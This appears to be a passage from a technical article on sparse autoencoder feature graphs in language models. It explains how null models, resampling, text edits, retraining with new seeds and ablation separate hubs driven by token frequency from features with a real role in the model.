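| Shuffling each feature's activations | Each feature's frequency and strengths | Features per token, bursts and position |
| Randomising the firing table | Each feature's frequency and the number of features on each token | Bursts, strengths and shared text structure |
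| Degree-preserving rewiring | Every feature's degree | Whether the degree itself is surprising |

A frequency-matched comparison, such as the one between carriers and equally frequent leaves in Pythia, needs enough features of similar frequency, and these are hard to find for hubs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report that only 33 of about 16,300 features in a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M fire on more than 2.7% of tokens, with frequencies among those 33 reaching 59%. A hub that fires on 30% of tokens may therefore have no good match.

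Two features can also have the same frequency but different opportunities to co-occur with other features. In a corpus of 1,000-token documents, for example, two features might each fire on 1% of tokens, one on about ten tokens in every document and the other on 200 tokens in 5% of the documents. If the researcher counts shared documents, the evenly spread feature can co-occur with every other feature in the dictionary, while the concentrated one can co-occur only with those that appear in its 5%. Matching features on document frequency as well as token frequency would control for this difference.

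The residual method fits a line through all the features and scores each one by its distance from the line:

$$\log k_i=a+b\log p_i+r_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the degree of feature $i$, $p_i$ is its frequency, and $r_i$ is the residual. The fit uses the whole dictionary, so it doesn't need close matches. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher has to drop features with no edges or add 1 to every degree. A straight line also fails for the most frequent features. In the Zipf example with 1,000 unrelated features and a threshold of 100 shared tokens, degree is close to 2,500 divided by rank for most features. The line would predict 2,500 edges for the most frequent feature, which can have only 999, so that feature would look badly under-connected even though every edge in the graph is due to chance.

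Shuffling simulates the chance graph directly, so it doesn't need a line. The researcher permutes each feature's activations across tokens, separately from every other feature, and rebuilds the graph with the same edge rule. Repeating this many times gives a range of degrees each feature could have by chance.

The line-break feature's five firings can fall on the soup recipe's eight tokens in 56 ways, few enough to check them all. If the other features stay where they are, only two of the 56 placements give the feature the four edges it really has, so chance would rarely produce all four. This doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because several of the recipe's features fire on line breaks and would fire together there in any list with the same layout.

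A plain shuffle also breaks up bursts. A legal feature might fire 50 times in one contract and never in the next ten documents, whereas its shuffled copy fires at a steady low rate. For time series, Masuda and colleagues describe joining the end of each series to its start to form a ring, then rotating each ring by a random amount. Applied to SAE features, this keeps every burst intact and destroys only the alignment between features.

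A different shuffle preserves each activation's position in its document. It swaps whole documents of equal length, separately for each feature, so an activation on the first token of one document moves to the first token of another. This accounts for the tiles that rebuild massive activations. If 62 tiles all fire on the first token of every document, their activations still coincide after the swap, so the null model predicts all 61 edges of each tile. A plain shuffle predicts almost none of these edges, so they would wrongly look like a major finding.

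Shuffling also changes how many features are active on each token. In a TopK SAE with $k=50$, every real token has exactly 50 active features, while the tokens in a shuffled copy have 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. To avoid this, one can treat the activations as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each feature and a column for each token, and randomise it by swaps. In the soup recipe, the vegetable feature fires on "leeks" but not on "2", and the number feature does the reverse. Swapping them puts the vegetable feature on "2" and the number feature on "leeks". Each feature still fires twice, and each token still has as many active features as before. Many thousands of swaps give a random table with the original row and column totals.

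This null model accounts for the slight lift that all pairs share when some tokens activate more features than others. The significance test gave the line-break feature and its partner an edge at a lift of 1.1, because they shared 11,000 tokens instead of the 10,000 expected by chance. The swapped table predicts about 11,000, so the edge disappears. But the control may also remove something real. If a model gathers information at full stops, the many features active there are part of the role full stops play in the model. Holding features per token fixed then raises the same difficulty as holding frequency fixed.

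Degree-preserving rewiring starts from the finished graph instead of the activations. It takes two edges, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, as long as neither new edge already exists. Every feature keeps its degree, so a hub with 999 edges has 999 edges in every randomised graph. We can therefore use the method to test which features a hub connects to, but not whether 999 edges is a surprising number.

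Randomising a graph by swapping the endpoints of its edges can leave it unchanged. In a graph of independent features with a count threshold, two features have an edge when the product of their frequencies is large enough. A swap would replace edges A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, which must not already be edges. The products $p_Ap_B$ and $p_Cp_D$ would then both be above the threshold, and $p_Ap_D$ and $p_Cp_B$ both below it. But each pair multiplies to $p_Ap_Bp_Cp_D$, which can't be both above and below the threshold squared. So no swap is possible, and the "randomised" graph is always the original one.

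For correlation graphs, Masuda and colleagues reject the usual rewiring as a null model because correlations constrain one another. If a hub correlates at 0.9 with each of two features, those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Graphs made from random data therefore contain many more triangles than rewired graphs, and comparing a real graph with rewired copies will show clustering that is only an artifact of this constraint. The constraint is weak for weak edges, which are most of a correlation hub's edges. Two features that each correlate at 0.2 with a hub can have almost any correlation with each other.

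### Chance edges in a LASSO graph

Resampling gives a further check, because an edge that appears by chance in one sample of text is unlikely to appear in the next. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* combines resampling with a shuffled null model and nodewise LASSO, the regression method that tries to drop indirect edges. A 2026 run on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B shows how much difference this kind of method can make.

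The SAE in that run has about 131,000 features, of which about 134 fire on an average token. For each feature, the procedure picks the features most strongly correlated with it and runs a LASSO regression on them. It keeps an edge between two features only if each feature's regression selects the other. It does this on 30 random samples of web text and on a copy of each sample with every feature's activations shuffled separately.

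| Samples in which an edge must appear | Edges found | Edges expected by chance | Share expected to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | Under 0.01% |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

A graph of every edge that appeared in any of the 30 samples would be nearly all noise. Requiring each edge to appear in at least two samples cuts the expected number of false edges by 99% and leaves about 55,000 edges beyond the number expected by chance. These figures are estimates because each sample has only one shuffled copy.

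The 302 most stable edges join 227 features, including small groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", "has been", and relative clauses with "which", "who" or "that". Many of the smallest groups seem to be duplicates of one feature. Grammar is as common as punctuation, and both are the sort of text structure that produces repeatable edges. Comparison with the shuffled copies removes coincidences, but it can't show whether two features are connected because the model relates them or because the things they represent tend to occur together in English.

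The run also provides little evidence about large hubs. A feature can't have more edges than candidates, and each edge requires selection in both directions, so the procedure limits degree before any analysis of structure. The 227 features have an average of 2.7 edges each.

### Changing the tokens

Changing a text can show whether its structure explains a feature's firing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies this test to features that seem to respond to reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and source of reasoning text, the researchers took the 100 features whose activations differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly, such as "wait" or "therefore", into text that contained no reasoning.

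The researchers put three tokens at the start of a passage, spread them through it, or replaced random words with them. They also inserted pairs and triples of tokens, or a token together with the words that usually come before it. For each feature, they divided the rise in mean activation by the standard deviation and kept the largest result from any form of insertion. They counted a feature as sensitive to tokens if this effect size was at least 0.2 and statistically significant.

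By that measure, 45% to 90% of the candidate "reasoning features" in each setting were sensitive to tokens, meaning that a few stray words could activate them. But an effect of 0.2 is small, and taking the best of several attempts makes it easier to reach by chance. With a stricter cut-off of 0.8, the share was still 23% to 66% in the 14 settings that cover Gemma 3 and a distilled DeepSeek model.

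The researchers then examined 248 features that had passed the insertion test. A language model proposed an explanation of what activated each feature and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on real reasoning. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but lowered the activation below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three examples of each kind. The researchers classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features.

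This standard is strict, because a feature that was right 99% of the time could still fail it if the language model searched hard enough. The researchers also say that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone. The result is best read as a warning about labels, since a feature that separates two kinds of text very well may be detecting a phrase that happens to occur in one of them.

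The same idea can test a hub's edges as well as its label. A researcher could insert closing brackets into a biology passage and see whether the bracket feature and its neighbours fire. If only the bracket feature fires, the edges probably came from the passages where brackets usually occur. If many neighbours fire too, either the model connects them to brackets or they are bracket detectors themselves, and their labels would help decide which.

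Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, go further and take token detection out of the dictionary. They give the SAE a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and add the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}=b+\ell_t+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

The vector $\ell_t$ starts as the model's activation when token $t$ appears alone after the start-of-text token, and training then adjusts it. For a comma, the features then have to reconstruct only how it differs from the average comma, because $\ell_t$ already supplies what all commas have in common.

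Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 Small SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Their own SAEs include a lookup table, and fewer than 5% of the features in them respond strongly to any single token. These SAEs also match the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. The evidence that the remaining features are more meaningful is weak, since it comes from hand-scoring 20 features per SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm worked mostly on GPT-2 Small, with a short check on Pythia-1.4B.

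A graph built from a tokenized SAE would have few comma detectors as hubs. It should still include a feature that fires on commas only in sentences about banks, because the lookup table's single vector per token can't encode the topic. It should also include a feature that tracks the distance from the last line break. Comparing the hubs of an ordinary SAE with those of a tokenized one would give a decent estimate of how many of the ordinary SAE's hubs are token detectors. It would not show whether the model uses those detectors, because the lookup table replaces them either way.

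### Filtering features and weighting edges

Winnicki and colleagues decide which features belong in their biology graph by comparing each feature's activations in the biology textbook with its activations in a world history and a geology textbook. A comma feature should be about equally active in all three, while an enzyme feature should be active mainly in certain chapters of the biology book.

The filter drops the least active features, ranks the rest by how much more active they are in biology than in the contrast books and by how strongly they concentrate in particular sections, and keeps the top 30,000. A language model then uses example sentences for each feature to judge whether the labelled concept is visible in them, belongs to biology, and fits the biology sentences better than the contrast sentences.

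This filter is a sensible way to get a readable map of biology, but as a control for frequency it has the mediator problem in an extreme form. Features for cause and effect, or for change over time, would be active in history and geology too, so the filter would probably drop them even if they organise much of what the model does with biology. The filter also favours features that concentrate in particular sections, and the main test of the graph is whether it recovers the book's chapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that chapter information enters the filter, although they don't use it to arrange the graph.

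One can also weight the edges by evidence from inside the model instead of removing features. A virtual weight $V_{ij}$ measures how well the direction that an upstream feature $i$ adds to the activations matches the direction that a downstream feature $j$ responds to. It depends only on the trained weights, not on any text, so a feature's frequency doesn't directly affect it. But with millions of features in a space of a few thousand dimensions, many unrelated features overlap by accident, so two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight. This problem is known as interference.

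A correction for interference multiplies the virtual weight by a measure of co-activation:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This quantity, $T_{ij}$, is called target-weighted expected residual attribution. It comes from work on transcoders that write to several layers, but one can also calculate it for SAE features. In one published example, researchers ranked the connections of a feature that makes the model name a game. Many of the top-ranked connections were baffling when they used virtual weight alone, and far more made sense when they used $T_{ij}$.

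However, the correction makes the score depend on frequency again. If the upstream and downstream features are simply on or off, the fraction in front of $V_{ij}$ is containment, the share of the downstream feature's tokens on which the upstream feature fires. By chance alone, containment is 100 times as high for the line-break feature as for the volcano feature. If these two features have the same virtual weight to some unrelated feature, their scores differ by the same factor, so a threshold on $T_{ij}$ could easily make the line-break feature a hub. Subtracting the upstream feature's average activation from the fraction would remove this chance component.

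The corrected weights also miss suppression between features. If one feature always switches another off, the two never fire together and $T_{ij}$ is zero, however strong the connection. The weights don't include effects that pass from one token to another through attention either. This is a serious gap for punctuation hubs, because if full stops are important because information collects there, that information reaches later tokens through attention.

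### Where a hub's edges lead

Two hubs with equal frequency and equal degree can have very different neighbours. The participation coefficient measures how evenly a feature's edges are spread over the graph's communities, which are groups of features with many edges among themselves:

$$P_i=1-\sum_s\left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the feature's degree and $k_{is}$ is the number of its edges that lead to community $s$. A feature whose 40 edges spread evenly over eight communities has five in each, so $P$ is $1-8\times(1/8)^2=0.875$. If 36 of the 40 lead to one community and four to another, $P$ is $1-0.9^2-0.1^2=0.18$. If all 40 lead to the same community, $P$ is zero.

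Because the formula uses shares, a higher degree doesn't necessarily mean a much higher coefficient, but the coefficient is somewhat biased downward for features with few edges. With eight communities of equal size and edges placed at random, its expected value is $0.875\,(1-1/k_i)$, which is 0.85 for a feature with 40 edges and 0.66 for one with four.

The sizes of the communities matter more. If 90% of the features belong to one community and 10% to another, 40 edges placed at random would split about 36 to 4, and a hub with no preference would score about 0.18. The coefficient therefore needs a null model. Degree-preserving rewiring is useful here because it holds the hub's degree fixed and changes only where the edges lead. Leaving the hub out when finding the communities is also wise, because a feature with edges everywhere can pull separate groups together, which would lower its own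 coefficient.

A low coefficient that differs clearly from the null model is good evidence that a hub is tied to a particular subject. A high coefficient is harder to interpret. Comma detectors and negation features would both score high, because commas and negations occur in all kinds of text.

### Other corpora and other seeds

A second corpus can help to separate frequency from role, because frequencies vary between kinds of text. Closing brackets might make up 1% of tokens on the web and 5% in source code. If the bracket feature's neighbours are mostly different in the two graphs, its edges depend on the kind of text, whereas keeping the same neighbours despite a fivefold change in frequency points to a more stable relationship. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* compares graphs from general web text and from a collection of biology texts, and finds both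 shared and corpus-specific structure. One would expect this if some hubs keep their neighbours across corpora and others don't, but a comparison of whole graphs doesn't show which hubs keep them.

Training the SAE again from another random start tests whether a hub belongs to the model or only to one SAE. Song and colleagues pair up the features of two such SAEs so as to make the average cosine similarity between partners as high as possible. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M the average is about 0.80, much better than many researchers had feared. But it depends heavily on how often a feature fires:

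| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A hub that reappears in the new SAE with a similarity of 0.95 is matched no better than other features that fire as often, so its reappearance is weak evidence of a special role. Failing to reappear is a bad sign for a frequent feature, and is what one would expect of the tiles. The edges need a separate test, since a feature can reappear with different neighbours.

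Tests on artificial data by Song and colleagues suggest another way frequency could raise a feature's degree. They grouped the true features into clusters, made some clusters more common than others, and trained an SAE with far fewer features than the data contained. The number of SAE features for a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.4, so a cluster twice as common as another got about 2.6 times as many. If the features for a common cluster resemble one another, they may all be linked in the graph, and each would then have a high degree because its subject is common. Matching individual features by frequency wouldn't remove this effect, because it comes from how many related features the SAE has, not from how often each one fires.

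Graphs based on ablation have a different stability problem, because a tiny change in the scores can push one feature out of a TopK code and let another in. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed features one at a time in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers. The set of active features in the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

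Some of an ablation hub's neighbours may therefore be neighbours only because they scored close to the cut-off. Li also finds that an attribution graph loses much of its content when transferred to an SAE trained from another seed, and that the lost part belongs to features that score just below the cut-off. Counting only neighbours that respond in several SAEs, or measuring changes in feature scores before TopK selection, would make the hub's degree more trustworthy.

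### Two features that fire equally often

Take an invented closing-bracket feature and an invented legal-text feature. Each fires on 1% of tokens in a mixed corpus, and each has 40 edges in a graph with a threshold on the phi coefficient. Matching on frequency can't separate them, and neither can the residual of degree on log frequency, which is identical for both. The following steps run roughly from cheap to expensive:

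1. Randomise the firing table many times, keeping each feature's frequency and the number of features per token, and repeat with rotated activations that keep the bursts. Discard any edge that the random versions often match.
2. Find the communities without the hub, then calculate its participation coefficient and compare it with rewired graphs.
3. Edit the text. Insert the hub's favourite tokens where they don't belong, paraphrase passages so that those tokens disappear, and record what the neighbours do.
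4. Rebuild the graph on a corpus in which the feature's frequency is very different.
5. Train the SAE again from several seeds, match the features and compare the edges.
6. Remove the feature from the model and compare the loss with that from removing other features of the same frequency, both per firing and in total.

Suppose the results are these:

| Step | Closing bracket | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
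| Randomised tables | All 40 edges remain | All 40 edges remain |
| Participation coefficient | 0.875 | 0.18 |
| Inserted tokens | The feature fires, with 3 of its neighbours | Neither the feature nor its neighbours fire |
| Paraphrases without those tokens | The feature stops firing | The feature still fires, with 33 of its neighbours |
| New corpus | Keeps 6 neighbours in source code | Keeps 31 neighbours in court judgments |
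| New seeds | Similarity of 0.93 | Similarity of 0.93 |
| Removal | Same loss as matched features | Higher loss than matched features, mostly on legal terms |

Chance doesn't explain either hub, because every edge remains when tested against the randomised tables. The bracket feature is a token detector whose neighbours depend on where brackets occur. Its high participation coefficient reflects how widely people use brackets, and the model doesn't seem to rely on it more than on other features. The legal feature responds to legal subject matter, keeps its neighbours when the wording changes, and helps the model predict legal language. Both hubs are similar across seeds, so neither is an accident of one training run, but this similarity doesn't distinguish them.

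Real features will often give less tidy results, and different combinations support different verdicts:

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Few edges survive the randomised tables | Frequency explains the degree, though the feature may still matter to the model |
| Edges survive randomisation, but not edited text or a new corpus | Text structure explains the degree |
| Edges survive both and lead mainly to one community | The feature is the hub of a subject |
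| Edges survive both and lead to many communities | The feature may have a general role, and its frequency is probably part of it |
| The feature or its edges vanish with a new seed | The hub belongs to the SAE more than to the model |
| Removal costs no more than removing matched features | The degree gives no sign of unusual importance |

The last of these conclusions depends on the text used for the removal test. In source code, removing the bracket feature might make the model leave brackets open, a serious mistake that is rare in ordinary prose. The feature would then have a real role, and it would fire often in code because that role is often needed there. Its edges would still be a poor guide to what it does, but subtracting its frequency would understate how much the model relies on it.
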